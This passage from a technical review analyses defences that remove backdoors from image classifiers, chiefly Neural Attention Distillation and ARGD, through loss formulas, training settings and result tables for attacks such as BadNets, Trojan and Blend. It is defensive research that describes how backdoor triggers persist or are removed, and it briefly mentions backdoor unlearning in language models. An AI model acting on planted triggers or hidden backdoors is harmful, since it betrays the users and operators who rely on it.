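- ViT-B/16 cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of 768 numbers for each, plus one further list for the image as a whole. To get a map, a defender could drop the extra list, sum the squares within each patch's list, and arrange the results in the original grid. All twelve of its main layers use the same grid, so the architecture has no group ends to mark where the maps should come from.

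These choices could affect how well NAD works, so they may partly explain a difference in results between a ResNet and a transformer. Comparing architectures therefore requires checking which layers the code matched, as well as the values of β.

### The loss weight

The loss weight β causes the most trouble of all the settings. Li and colleagues tested NAD with a coarse range of β values against each attack and found that a larger β lowered the ASR but could also damage clean accuracy. At β = 50,000, the repaired network lost more than 50% of its accuracy. At β = 20,000, in the test with the BadNets trigger in the centre of the image, accuracy fell only from 83.23% to 80.41%. The tests are not directly comparable, but they suggest that multiplying a good value by two or three can ruin the network.

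One proposed rule for choosing the loss weight β is to increase it until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable threshold. The reasoning is that a larger β always improves backdoor removal, so the largest value that keeps accuracy acceptable should give the lowest attack success rate (ASR).

A defender can carry out this procedure without the trigger, because it requires measuring clean accuracy alone. Each new value needs another student but can reuse the same teacher, so trying eight values would take the equivalent of only four passes through the CIFAR-10 training set.

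Measuring the accuracy is more awkward than it sounds. The defender needs clean images that the student did not train on, and these have to come out of an already small clean set. If 500 of the 2,500 images are held back, the standard error of a measured accuracy near 80% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 points either way. NAD's average loss of accuracy with 5% clean data was 2.66 points, which is smaller than that margin. With a clean set of 500 images and 100 held back, the margin grows to nearly eight points. The defender would notice a collapse like the one at 50,000 but could easily miss a loss of two or three points. Comparing all candidates on the same held-out images reduces the noise somewhat.

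A more serious problem is that the rule limits the loss of accuracy without showing that the backdoor is gone. Suppose an attack needs a β of 15,000 to remove, but accuracy falls to the defender's threshold at 8,000. The defender will stop at 8,000 with a network that performs well on clean images but still responds to the trigger. Measurements on clean images alone won't let the defender tell this case from a successful repair.

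Wu and colleagues found signs of this conflict when they varied NAD's second weight, β₂, on CIFAR-10. They attacked a PreAct-ResNet18 with BadNets and Blended at 5% poisoning. A large β₂ severely reduced clean accuracy, but Blended's ASR stayed high without strong distillation. A defender who put clean accuracy first would therefore have chosen a weight that left the Blended backdoor in place.

The assumption that a larger β always helps also has limited support. It rests on coarse curves for six attacks on small WRN-16-1 networks, and the trend may be partly misleading at the largest values of β, because a damaged network can have a low ASR simply by no longer classifying reliably. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has an ASR of 10%, and one that never predicts the target class has an ASR of zero. A very large β also ties the student more closely to a teacher that may keep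 much of the backdoor. For example, fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 75.08% against CL.

For these reasons, the results of NAD with β tuned for each attack are best read as an upper limit on what a defender could achieve. If the tuning used the measured ASR, no defender could reproduce it. Wu and colleagues argue that benchmarks should measure sensitivity to settings as part of a method's performance, alongside its best ASR and accuracy.

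A defender who follows the accuracy rule should therefore decide in advance how much accuracy to give up, based on how much harm a surviving backdoor would do. Accepting a loss of five points instead of one allows a larger β, which should weaken the backdoor more, judging by the trend in Li and colleagues' tests. The defender can't measure the size of that benefit without knowing the trigger.

### When to stop

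Longer training can also make the student overfit to its teacher. This happened when Li and colleagues trained students for 20 epochs against BadNets and CL, with teachers fine-tuned for the usual ten. Those teachers were only partly free of the backdoor.

Their remedy is early stopping. The defender watches accuracy on held-out clean images and stops once it has not improved significantly for a few epochs, for example at epoch 5. In their run with the squared sum against BadNets, clean accuracy and ASR settled at about the same time:

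| Epoch | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.91% | 9.81% |
| 3 | 81.12% | 5.12% |
| 4 | 80.83% | 5.80% |
| 5 | 81.55% | 4.21% |

Clean accuracy was a useful guide here only because it happened to level off at the same time as the backdoor's effect. If a backdoor took longer to remove, clean accuracy would not show it. The changes in accuracy after epoch 3 are also far too small to detect with a few hundred held-out images, so in practice the rule is close to "stop after about five epochs".

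Under the published schedule, the learning rate would fall to 10⁻¹⁰ by epochs 19 and 20, and the student's weights would hardly change during the second half of a 20-epoch run. Either the overfitting happened in the first few epochs or the 20-epoch test used a slower schedule. If the learning rate falls as fast as published, the schedule already has much of the effect of early stopping.

BackdoorBench trains the student for about 1,000 updates on CIFAR-10, compared with 400 in the original recipe, and its listed settings for NAD include no early stopping. Longer training gives the classification loss more time to restore accuracy, but also gives the student more time to copy what is left of the backdoor in the teacher. A poor result for NAD under these settings could therefore be partly due to the length of training.

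Repeating NAD may not remove what is left of the backdoor after the first round. When Li and colleagues ran five rounds against BadNets, the ASR did not fall any further, and in some cases it rose by about two points, which may be just variation between runs. They suggest that the first round has already aligned the backdoor neurons with the benign ones, and that more rounds turn the network's attention back towards the trigger.

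A simpler explanation is that later rounds have little left to correct. If each round fine-tunes the latest student to make the next teacher, the two networks will have similar attention maps on clean images, so the attention loss will be small. Any part of the backdoor that does not show up on clean images will be missing from both sets of maps, and more rounds will not add information about it. BadNets is also a poor test of repetition because one round already brings its ASR below 5%. Trojan would have been a better test because its ASR is still 19.63% after one round, which leaves more room for improvement.

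### How much clean data

The amount of clean data has a larger effect than the operator or the number of rounds. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the ASR before repair averaged 99.04% over the six attacks. NAD reduced that average to 35.93% with 1% clean data, 7.22% with 5%, and nearly zero with 20%. Clean accuracy fell by 4.69 points with 1% clean data and 2.66 points with 5%.

At an average ASR of 35.93%, the backdoor is weaker but still usable, since an attacker who can retry would need about three attempts on average. Ordinary fine-tuning reached a similar ASR, 37.36%, with 5% clean data, so NAD reduced ASR about as much with 500 CIFAR-10 images as fine-tuning did with 2,500. With 5% clean data, NAD's ASR varied widely by attack, from 2.52% for SIG to 19.63% for Trojan.

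With 20% of the clean training data, the advantage over some other methods narrows. MCR also removed nearly all of the six backdoors, though it took longer to converge, while fine-tuning left the ASR about ten points higher than both did. Fine-pruning barely improved with more than 5% of the data. But 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set is 10,000 images, far more than defenders usually have.

More data also means more training if the number of epochs stays the same. In batches of 64, ten epochs are 80 updates with 500 images, 400 with 2,500, and 1,570 with 10,000. With the published learning-rate schedule, the student gets only 16 updates at the highest rate when the clean set has 500 images. The weak result at 1% could therefore come partly from too few updates, as well as from too little variety in the images. A defender with 500 images could partly test this by training for more epochs at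 the higher rates and checking whether held-out accuracy improves, but would again be unable to see the effect on the backdoor.

The amount of clean data needed also depends on the kind of network. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) cites experiments on graph neural networks, which process data made up of nodes and the links between them. Fine-tuning needed 20% clean data to bring the ASR below 25%, and distillation needed 15%. NAD did considerably better on image classifiers with 5%, so a clean set that is adequate for a convolutional network may be far too small for another kind.

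## What the attention loss adds to fine-tuning, and why

NAD is fine-tuning with one extra loss term. Measuring that term's contribution requires running both methods on the same network, with the same images and training settings. Li and colleagues nearly did this in their main experiment, which compared NAD with fine-tuning, fine-pruning and MCR on six attacks.

### The six-attack comparison

All four methods repaired the same backdoored WRN-16-1 networks with the same 5% of clean data. The Refool network classified GTSRB traffic signs, and the other five classified CIFAR-10 images. Fine-tuning used NAD's settings and ran until it converged. For fine-pruning, Li and colleagues chose the share of deleted neurons so that clean accuracy matched NAD's. For MCR, they took the network at $t = 0.3$ on a curve that started and ended at the same backdoored network.

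| ASR after repair | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | MCR | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 17.18% | 99.73% | 4.65% | 4.77% |
| Trojan | 100% | 71.76% | 41.00% | 41.25% | 19.63% |
| Blend | 99.97% | 36.60% | 93.62% | 64.33% | 4.04% |
| CL | 99.21% | 75.08% | 29.88% | 32.95% | 9.18% |
| SIG | 99.91% | 9.18% | 74.26% | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Refool | 95.16% | 14.38% | 63.49% | 8.76% | 3.18% |
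| **Average ASR** | 99.04% | 37.36% | 67.00% | 25.59% | 7.22% |
| **Average clean accuracy** | 83.50% | 80.61% | 80.50% | 79.81% | 80.83% |

Fine-tuning alone lowers clean accuracy by 2.89 points and NAD lowers it by 2.66, so the attention loss cuts the average ASR by another 30 points without reducing accuracy further. Trojan, Blend and CL account for 83% of that reduction, because fine-tuning alone removes most of the other three backdoors. Trojan is still the hardest backdoor for NAD to remove, and the model still assigns about one in five triggered images to the target class.

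MCR did better than NAD on BadNets and SIG by less than a point, which is within the variation between runs. It did much worse on Blend, CL and Trojan. Li and colleagues suspect that the complicated noise in these attacks makes the curve hard to train. When they also tried a curve from the backdoored network to its fine-tuned copy, MCR's ASR rose on all six attacks.

The comparison favours NAD in that Li and colleagues chose β separately for each attack, while MCR's $t$ stayed at 0.3 and fine-tuning had no comparable setting. With fixed settings and a larger network, the attention loss helps less consistently. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) reports an ASR of 97.69% for NAD and 96.11% for fine-tuning on the Blended attack, but 47.83% for NAD and 78.44% for fine-tuning on LF, an attack that hides its trigger in the low frequencies of the image.

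### Augmentation, all-target attacks and a centred trigger

Li and colleagues also tested data augmentation without the attention loss, using Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and a small version of Cutout that blanks a 3×3 square. The average ASR was still 69.69% with Mixup and 59.80% with Cutout, so augmentation does not explain NAD's results. It does have a large effect on fine-tuning, though. The ASR of the SIG attack was 9.18% after the standard fine-tuning and 99.95% after the Cutout run.

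The paper concludes that augmentation weakens a backdoor only when the altered images resemble the trigger. For example, the black borders of shifted images may look like the BadNets checkerboard. The paper's own results fit this explanation poorly. Cutout, which adds a black square to images, left a lower attack success rate against Blend (15.30%), whose trigger is random noise over the whole image, than against BadNets (28.17%), whose trigger is a small patch.

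In another test, NAD reduced the ASR of an all-target version of BadNets from 79% to 9.7%. In an all-target attack, the trigger makes the network label each image as the class after its true one, instead of labeling every image as the same class.

Li and colleagues also compared NAD with retraining on correctly labeled images that contain the trigger, using either the real trigger or one reconstructed by MESA, a trigger-recovery method. All three approaches brought the ASR for BadNets below 5%. On CL, retraining left an ASR of 31.23% with the reconstructed trigger and 25.23% with the real one, compared with 9.18% for NAD. Training directly against the real trigger should be hard to beat, so the retraining runs may have been a weak baseline.

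The last test was an attempt to evade NAD. The objects in CIFAR-10 pictures are mostly in the middle, so a trigger placed there shifts the attention map less than one in the corner. Li and colleagues moved the BadNets trigger to the centre and scaled its pixel values to make fainter versions:

| Trigger strength | ASR before repair | After fine-tuning | After NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.85% | 7.51% | 4.92% |
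| 0.5 | 99.87% | 7.65% | 3.98% |
| 0.8 | 99.97% | 12.65% | 4.08% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 90.77% | 5.83% |

At full strength, a trigger in the centre of the image survives fine-tuning almost intact, but NAD removes it about as well as it removes one in the corner. Li and colleagues conjecture that clean images overwrite a trigger in the centre less easily. That would not explain why fine-tuning removes fainter triggers from the same place. The attack is also mild, since the attacker moves the trigger but does not train the network to resist distillation.

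The result suggests that NAD does not depend on moving the network's attention from the trigger's location to the object's. If it did, a trigger on top of the object should have been harder to remove.

### A student cleaner than its teacher

The teachers' own ASRs are not reported, but the fine-tuning column in the main table gives a rough estimate of them, because each teacher came from nearly the same procedure. On CL, a teacher with an ASR of about 75% produced a student with an ASR of 9.18%. On Trojan, a teacher at about 72% produced a student at 19.63%. The student has a lower ASR than fine-tuning alone on all six attacks.

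This is odd, because nothing in the loss requires the student to improve on its teacher. If the student had the teacher's weights, its attention loss would be zero and its classification loss would equal the teacher's, which fine-tuning has already made small. The teacher's weights are therefore close to a minimum of the student's total loss, even though they still contain most of the CL backdoor. The student's low ASR must come from the path training takes and when it stops, which fits the finding that students overfit to their teachers in longer runs.

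The teacher's quality still matters. Xu, Tao and colleagues write in *MEDIC* that NAD's effectiveness "hinges on the quality of the first finetuning step". The table partly supports this, since CL and Trojan, the attacks that best survive fine-tuning, also have the highest ASRs after NAD. But teacher quality cannot explain why the student improves on fine-tuning by 66 points on CL.

### The case for pooled maps

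Li and colleagues attribute the attention loss's benefit to the pooling of channels. A backdoored network's response to the trigger may be scattered over many channels, as they show for the last residual group on one BadNets image, and the attention map combines these channels into a single value at each position. They also think the map provides extra gradient to neurons that clean images do not activate. Fine-tuning has already weakened the teacher's response to the trigger and strengthened its response to ordinary features, and the student learns both changes from the teacher.

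Their main evidence is an experiment on BadNets that matched raw activations instead of attention maps:

| Method | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100% | 85.65% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 17.18% | 81.22% |
| Matching raw activations | 98.44% | 82.66% |
| Matching attention maps | 3.81% | 81.85% |

Matching raw activations did far worse than plain fine-tuning, which has no matching loss. If the raw activations had merely lacked useful information, the attack success rate (ASR) should have ended near the 17% of plain fine-tuning. The extra loss seems to have protected the backdoor, so the result doesn't show that pooling sends a signal to backdoor neurons.

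A likely reason is that raw matching kept the student close to its starting weights. In the last residual group, it constrains 64 times as many values per image as the attention map does. The teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the student, so most of those values probably agree already, and any large change in the student's weights would change them. The student's clean accuracy is also the closest to the original network's, as one would expect if its weights had changed little. Li and colleagues do not say what loss weight they used for raw activations, and a smaller one might have given a very different result.

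Later experiments suggest that raw activations can be a useful target. Xu and colleagues trained a new network from random weights to match the activations of a backdoored one, giving more weight to neurons that were important for each clean image. The new network's average ASR over nine attacks was 8.5%, compared with 36% without the importance weights. Because this student started from random weights, it had no existing backdoor for the matching to preserve.

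In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) compared losses on encoders, which are networks that turn images into features for a later classifier. With the same teacher and student, the average ASR was 11.62% for attention losses and 14.88% for feature losses. Attention maps again gave a lower ASR, but the gap was about three points instead of 95.

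### What gradient reaches a silent neuron?

NAD's squared maps give an activation of zero no gradient, and the full formula shows how weakly active channels fare. Let $a_{iu}$ be the student's activation in channel $i$ at position $u$, and let $m$ be its squared-sum map. Write $s = m/\|m\|_2$ for the scaled map, $t$ for the teacher's scaled map, and $D = \|s - t\|_2$ for the attention loss. When the maps differ, the chain rule gives

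$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial a_{iu}} = 2\,a_{iu}\,g_u, \qquad g_u = \frac{(s \cdot t)\,s_u - t_u}{D\,\|m\|_2}.$$

The factor $g_u$ is the same for every channel at a given position, so pooling creates a shared signal. But a channel with an activation of 0.01 gets a hundredth of the gradient that a channel with an activation of 1 gets. A small gradient step on the activations themselves would therefore multiply all the channels at that position by the same factor, and the ratio between backdoor and benign channels would not change.

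In Li and colleagues' comparison of operators, squared maps gave lower ASRs than maps of absolute values. This suggests that reaching weakly active neurons is not the key to NAD. If it were, maps of absolute values should do better, because with $p = 1$ the gradient is $g_u$ times the sign of the activation, so weak and strong channels get equally large signals.

By this argument, matching raw activations should also do better, yet this kind of matching left the ASR at 98.44%. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a_{iu} - b_{iu})^2$, where $b_{iu}$ is the teacher's activation, its gradient is $a_{iu} - b_{iu}$, so a silent channel in the student receives a nonzero gradient whenever the same channel is active in the teacher.

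NAD takes its attention maps from the outputs of residual groups. A Wide ResNet does not apply ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to these outputs, so they are rarely exactly zero. Each block does apply ReLU internally, and a neuron there that outputs zero on every clean image gets no gradient from either the attention loss or plain fine-tuning. Weight decay still shrinks that neuron's weights, but only by about 1% over NAD's published schedule.

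Training can still affect a silent neuron indirectly. Changes to the weights in earlier layers alter the neuron's input, so it may start to respond to clean images or stop responding to the trigger. Later layers may also stop using its output. Removing the backdoor through these indirect effects requires large changes elsewhere in the network.

A loss can also reach silent channels without adding up channels at each position. *NBA* (Ying and Wu, 2024) matches Gram matrices, in which each entry is the product of two channels' activations, summed over all positions. A silent channel can then receive gradient through its products with active channels, provided the teacher's matrix is not zero in those entries. *NBA* reports an ASR of 2.55% with this loss alone, so other summaries of the channels can work too.

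### Disruption and relearning

A different explanation is that NAD damages the whole network, and training on clean images then restores only the ordinary task. The early epochs of Li and colleagues' BadNets runs seem to fit this explanation. The network started with an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 85.86%.

| Attention map | ASR, epoch 1 | Accuracy, epoch 1 | ASR, epoch 2 | Accuracy, epoch 2 |
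|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of absolute values | 11.81% | 66.72% | 16.34% | 79.92% |
| Sum of absolute values | 9.38% | 68.81% | 10.82% | 79.34% |
| Mean of squares | 1.98% | 47.52% | 8.86% | 78.14% |
| Sum of squares | 1.36% | 47.25% | 9.81% | 77.91% |

When the ASR was 1.36%, the network misclassified more than half of clean images, so the low ASR does not show that the backdoor was almost gone. If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, the ASR would be about 5.9% even without a backdoor, so the network was evidently predicting the target class unusually rarely. As accuracy recovered in the second epoch, the ASR rose in all four runs, which means part of the backdoor had survived, though most of it did not return. The squared maps damaged the network most in the first epoch and also gave the lowest final ASRs.

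NAD's high learning rate cannot be the whole cause, because the fine-tuning baseline used the same settings and still left a 75.08% attack success rate on CL. The attention loss must add to the disruption or direct it.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, offer a reason why fine-tuning changes so little. Using a linear approximation of the network around its current weights, they show that the change in its outputs is proportional to the residual, the difference between the training labels and the network's current predictions. A backdoored network already classifies most clean images correctly, so the residual is small. They did not apply this argument to NAD's loss, but the attention loss can supply a separate error signal. Even if every predicted label is right, the student's attention maps can differ from the teacher's, and a large β can make the update large even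 when that difference is small.

The idea of disturbing a network before fine-tuning is older than NAD. In 2018, Liu and colleagues suggested that a stronger version of fine-pruning could add noise to the weights before fine-tuning. *PBP* (2024) similarly perturbs the weights of malware classifiers first, since fine-tuning them on clean data without this step often led back to the backdoored behaviour. *BAN* (2024) instead adds noise to the neurons during fine-tuning.

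### Removing backdoors without a teacher

Several experiments show that disruption can remove a backdoor without attention maps. In the most direct test, Zhu and colleagues first trained the network on a few clean images with deliberately wrong labels, which ruined both the ordinary task and the backdoor, then retrained it on correctly labelled images. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a reflection backdoor, they used 50 images for the first step and 5,000 for the second. The ASR fell from 100% to 2.10%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.09% to 92.07%.

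They also compared forgetting and relearning with NAD on a backdoor made by attaching a small trigger-detecting network to the classifier. The score was clean accuracy minus ASR, divided by the original accuracy. With a clean set of 10%, continued training on clean images scored 40.11% and NAD scored 81.24%, so the attention loss added about 41 points. Forgetting and relearning scored 96.21%. With a clean set of 1%, it scored 89.04% and NAD scored 56.35%.

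Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, varied the learning rate of ordinary fine-tuning. Low rates left the backdoor in place or removed it slowly over 100 epochs. A rate of 0.1 removed it within one epoch but reduced clean accuracy. They then alternated between high and low rates, which cut the attack success rate of a Blended attack from 99.8% to 8.1% and kept accuracy near 94%.

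Those runs used the whole training set with clean labels. With only 10% of it, the same schedule left the Blended attack's success rate at 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. A high learning rate may therefore not be enough when the clean set is small, as it is in the settings NAD is meant for.

Other studies also link higher learning rates to stronger backdoor removal. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that large initial learning rates speed up removal, but only for strongly convex losses, which neural networks do not have. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training Llama 3 language models to remove one backdoor weakened their other backdoors more at higher learning rates.

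Wei and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks on all the available clean images, then drew a straight line in weight space from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones and continued along it. For most attacks, the ASR was still high at the fine-tuned weights but dropped sharply somewhat further along the line, with little effect on clean accuracy.

Their explanation assumes that the original weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$ are at a minimum of the backdoor loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$, which is the loss on triggered images labelled with the target class. If $\Delta$ is the change that fine-tuning makes and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at the start, then moving $t$ times as far gives

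$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta_{\text{init}} + t\Delta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta_{\text{init}}) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta .$$

Doubling the distance roughly quadruples the increase in backdoor loss, as long as the approximation holds. A flatter minimum has a smaller $H$, so the backdoor should survive a larger change. When Wei and colleagues trained BadNets networks towards increasingly flat minima, the ASR after fine-tuning rose from 26.30% to 71.24%.

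Their repair pushes the final layer's weights as far from their original values as it can while keeping the clean loss low. It holds the overall size of those weights fixed, since enlarging them would add distance without changing the predictions. On the Blended attack, fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 96.11%, while this method left 0.22% with a clean accuracy of 92.29%.

The kind of change matters as well as its size. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) used 2% clean data to fine-tune ResNet-18 networks attacked at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%. Ordinary fine-tuning left an average ASR of 74.36%. Replacing the final classifier with random weights before fine-tuning the whole network lowered this to 52.60%. Freezing the random classifier and training only the earlier layers, so that the features had to adapt to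 it, lowered the ASR to 15.11%. Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 94% in all three cases.

### Separating the two explanations

None of these experiments switched NAD's attention loss on and off while keeping the amount of disruption equal. Four controls would help:

- Fine-tune without the attention loss, at a learning rate high enough to bring accuracy down to about 47% in the first epoch. A final ASR as low as NAD's would show that disruption is enough.
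- Run NAD at a low learning rate for more epochs, so that accuracy never collapses. If the pooled maps do the work, the backdoor should still disappear.
- Shuffle the teacher's maps among the clean images. The student would still receive large updates, but from maps that belong to other pictures.
- Record how far the weights move in each run, and compare attention maps, raw activations and plain fine-tuning at equal distances.

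One of Li and colleagues' experiments counts against disruption as the full explanation. When they used the backdoored network as the teacher and its fine-tuned copy as the student, the ASR fell only slightly. The distance between two maps is the same whichever network is the student, so the attention loss should have started at about the same size as in standard NAD. If any large disturbance were enough, the student should also have lost its backdoor. The attention loss probably both pushes the student away from its original weights and, through the teacher's maps, influences which behaviour returns as the student recovers.

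## Attention relation graph distillation

ARGD keeps NAD's teacher, student and clean set, and adds two terms to the loss. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) object that NAD compares maps only at the same depth and ignores how the maps within one network relate to each other. Each group computes its output from the previous group's output, so these relations might carry information that three separate maps miss.

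They argue that matching the attention maps alone is easily biased when the clean set is small, which leaves part of the backdoor in place and lowers accuracy. They also warn of a "cliff-like" decline in the defence when the relations between maps are missing. They cite Zagoruyko and Komodakis for this, but those experiments on attention transfer involved no backdoors, so the case for ARGD depends on its own experiments.

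### Building the graph

For each clean image, ARGD builds one small graph for the teacher and one for the student:

1. Compute an attention map at the end of each residual group, using the mean of the squared activations. These maps are the nodes of the graph.
2. For every pair of nodes, resize the smaller map to the size of the larger one.
3. Measure the Euclidean distance between the two maps. This distance is the weight of the edge that joins them.

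With $A^i$ as the attention map of group $i$, and $\Gamma_{ij}$ as the resizing step, the edges are

$$E^{ij} = \left\| \Gamma_{ij}(A^i) - \Gamma_{ij}(A^j) \right\|_2 .$$

WRN-16-1 has three residual groups, so its graph has three nodes and three edges. To compare the first group with the third, ARGD enlarges the third group's 8×8 map to 32×32. The idea of using a graph comes from an earlier distillation method that related different images to each other, whereas ARGD relates different depths of the network for a single image.

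Xia and colleagues describe an edge as the similarity between two maps, but their formula gives a larger value when the maps are less alike.

The formula also doesn't specify whether ARGD scales the maps to length 1 before measuring an edge, as NAD does before comparing maps. Without scaling, the edges would depend heavily on the network's overall activation strength, since doubling every activation in the student would quadruple its maps and its edges. The edge values in the paper's one example lie between 0.73 and 0.98, which fits scaled maps, since two of those can be at most 1.41 apart. The scaling would have to come after the resizing, because enlarging a 16×16 map to 32×32 by repeating each value doubles the map's length, which would put it at least 1 away from any map of length 1. Anyone re-implementing ARGD should take this step from the code that Xia and colleagues released.

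### The node and edge losses

The node loss is NAD's attention loss, averaged over the $k$ residual groups instead of summed. The edge loss is the average squared difference between the teacher's edges and the student's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edge}} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left( E_T^{ij} - E_S^{ij} \right)^2 .$$

If the maps are scaled, a student that matches all of the teacher's maps also has the right edges. Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the student's and teacher's maps after resizing. The triangle inequality then gives

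$$\left| E_S^{ij} - E_T^{ij} \right| \le \| a_i - b_i \|_2 + \| a_j - b_j \|_2 ,$$

so the edges can be wrong only to the extent that the maps are. The edge loss thus has no separate target of its own. It can only change which errors training corrects first.

The edge loss penalises only errors that differ from one depth to the next. Suppose that each map has two positions and that the teacher's map is (0.71, 0.71) at two different depths, so the edge between them is zero. Student A has (0.57, 0.82) at both depths. Student B has (0.57, 0.82) at one depth and (0.82, 0.57) at the other. Every student map is 0.17 away from the teacher's, so the node loss is the same for both students. Student A's edge is also zero, but student B's is 0.35, so only student B has an edge loss.

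This bias may not be the right one for removing a backdoor. In the backdoored networks that Li and colleagues examined, the attention maps of triggered images concentrated on the trigger at all three depths, so the error was consistent across depths. The comparison is loose because ARGD never trains on triggered images, but it gives no reason to expect relations between depths to expose a backdoor particularly well.

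### A published example

Xia and colleagues give two of the three edge values for one BadNets image with its trigger:

| Edge | Fine-tuned teacher | NAD's student | ARGD's student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 1 and 2 | 0.890 | 0.984 | 0.913 |
| Groups 2 and 3 | 0.873 | 0.734 | 0.794 |

Over these two edges, the edge loss of NAD's student is

$$\frac{(0.890-0.984)^2 + (0.873-0.734)^2}{2} = \frac{0.0088 + 0.0193}{2} \approx 0.0141,$$

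and that of ARGD's student is

$$\frac{(0.890-0.913)^2 + (0.873-0.794)^2}{2} = \frac{0.0005 + 0.0062}{2} \approx 0.0034 .$$

ARGD's student is about four times closer to the teacher by this measure. Over 90% of its remaining error comes from the edge between groups 2 and 3, which involves the deepest map, the one that matters most for the prediction.

Some improvement is expected because ARGD, unlike NAD, trains the student to reduce this quantity. In the example, the improvement carried over to a triggered image, although training used only clean ones. But the example covers a single image, omits the values for the backdoored network before repair, and cannot show that closer edges cause a lower ASR.

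### The embedding loss

The third loss compares every student map with every teacher map, which makes nine pairs in WRN-16-1, and learns how much each pair should count. ARGD first pools each map to a fixed size ($\psi$), multiplies it by a learned matrix $W$ and applies an activation function $\sigma$. The result is a short list of numbers, the map's embedding. A second learned matrix, $w_j$, turns the embeddings of student map $i$ and teacher map $j$ into a score, and a softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 for each student map:

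$$R^i = \sigma\left( W^i\, \psi(A^i) \right), \qquad r^{ij} = \frac{\exp\left( R_S^{i\top} w_j R_T^j \right)}{\sum_m \exp\left( R_S^{i\top} w_m R_T^m \right)} .$$

The loss is the weighted sum of the distances:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r^{ij} \left\| \Gamma_{ij}(A_S^i) - \Gamma_{ij}(A_T^j) \right\|_2 .$$

The paper uses β for the weights $r^{ij}$, but they are unrelated to NAD's distillation weight. Its printed formula also swaps the indices, presumably by mistake, so the weight for student map $i$ and teacher map $j$ multiplies the distance between student map $j$ and teacher map $i$.

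Unlike the node and edge losses, the embedding loss can be above zero even when the student's maps equal the teacher's. In the published example, the teacher's map for group 2 is at distance 0.890 from its map for group 1 and 0.873 from its map for group 3. A student map for group 2 that matched the teacher's would be at distance 0 from it but at those same distances from the other two. With equal weights, it would contribute 0.59 to the loss, and the two large distances would pull it away from the map it already matches.

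Training can also lower the loss by changing the weights without changing the student. The loss for each student map is lowest when all the weight is on the nearest teacher map. Because the teacher began as a copy of the student, the nearest map is probably the one at the same depth. In that case the embedding loss becomes the sum of the same-depth distances, which is the node loss with three times the weight (again assuming scaled maps). It may therefore do little more than strengthen NAD's original loss. The paper does not report the learned weights, which would show whether this happens.

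### Adding the losses

ARGD adds the three terms to the classification loss without any weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{node}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{edge}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}} .$$

If the method runs this way in practice, the defender has no β to choose, which would remove the most troublesome setting in NAD. NAD's β values of 500 to 20,000 probably compensate for code that averages squared differences over positions. The printed node loss uses plain distances, which are much larger, so they need less weighting. If the product $s \cdot t$ of the scaled maps is 0.95 at every depth, the node loss is 0.32, about three times the cross-entropy of a student that gives the correct class a probability of 90%.

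The edge loss is much weaker than the node loss, at least with scaled maps. At the edge values of NAD's student in the published example, a small change in an edge changes the edge loss by about 0.06 or 0.09 per unit, while a small change in the distance between two maps at the same depth changes the node loss by 0.33 per unit. Because the edge loss is squared, its effect also fades as the student's edges approach the teacher's. Yet adding the edge loss produced the largest improvement in the paper's experiments, so either a weak additional loss makes a surprising difference or the code weights or scales the terms in a way that the formulas omit.

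None of the three terms helps with dormant neurons, because they all use squared maps, as NAD does.

### Results on six attacks

Xia and colleagues repaired WRN-16-1 networks with 5% clean data, a batch size of 64, an initial learning rate of 0.1 and ten epochs of distillation. All six attacks were on CIFAR-10. The fine-tuning baseline trained the fine-tuned teacher for another ten epochs, so it had as much total training as the distillation methods.

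| ASR after repair | No repair | Fine-tuning | MCR | NAD | ARGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 4.56% | 3.12% | 3.62% | 2.10% |
| Trojan | 99.81% | 3.57% | 2.56% | 2.91% | 1.97% |
| Blend | 79.42% | 3.08% | 70.06% | 2.33% | 0.12% |
| SIG | 99.98% | 9.12% | 3.69% | 11.78% | 1.83% |
| CL | 45.94% | 11.42% | 16.56% | 9.56% | 5.32% |
| Refool | 100% | 5.96% | 8.94% | 4.02% | 3.12% |
| **Average ASR** | 87.53% | 6.29% | 17.49% | 5.70% | 2.41% |
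| **Average clean accuracy** | 81.66% | 79.31% | 79.10% | 79.04% | 80.38% |

The preprint gives NAD's ASR on BadNets as 3.29%. The 3.62% above comes from the published conference version and, unlike the preprint's figure, matches the average.

ARGD has the lowest ASR on every attack and loses the least accuracy on average. A clean network with 80.38% accuracy would have an ASR of about 2.2% from ordinary mistakes alone, so ARGD's average ASR of 2.41% is close to the lowest a defender could hope for.

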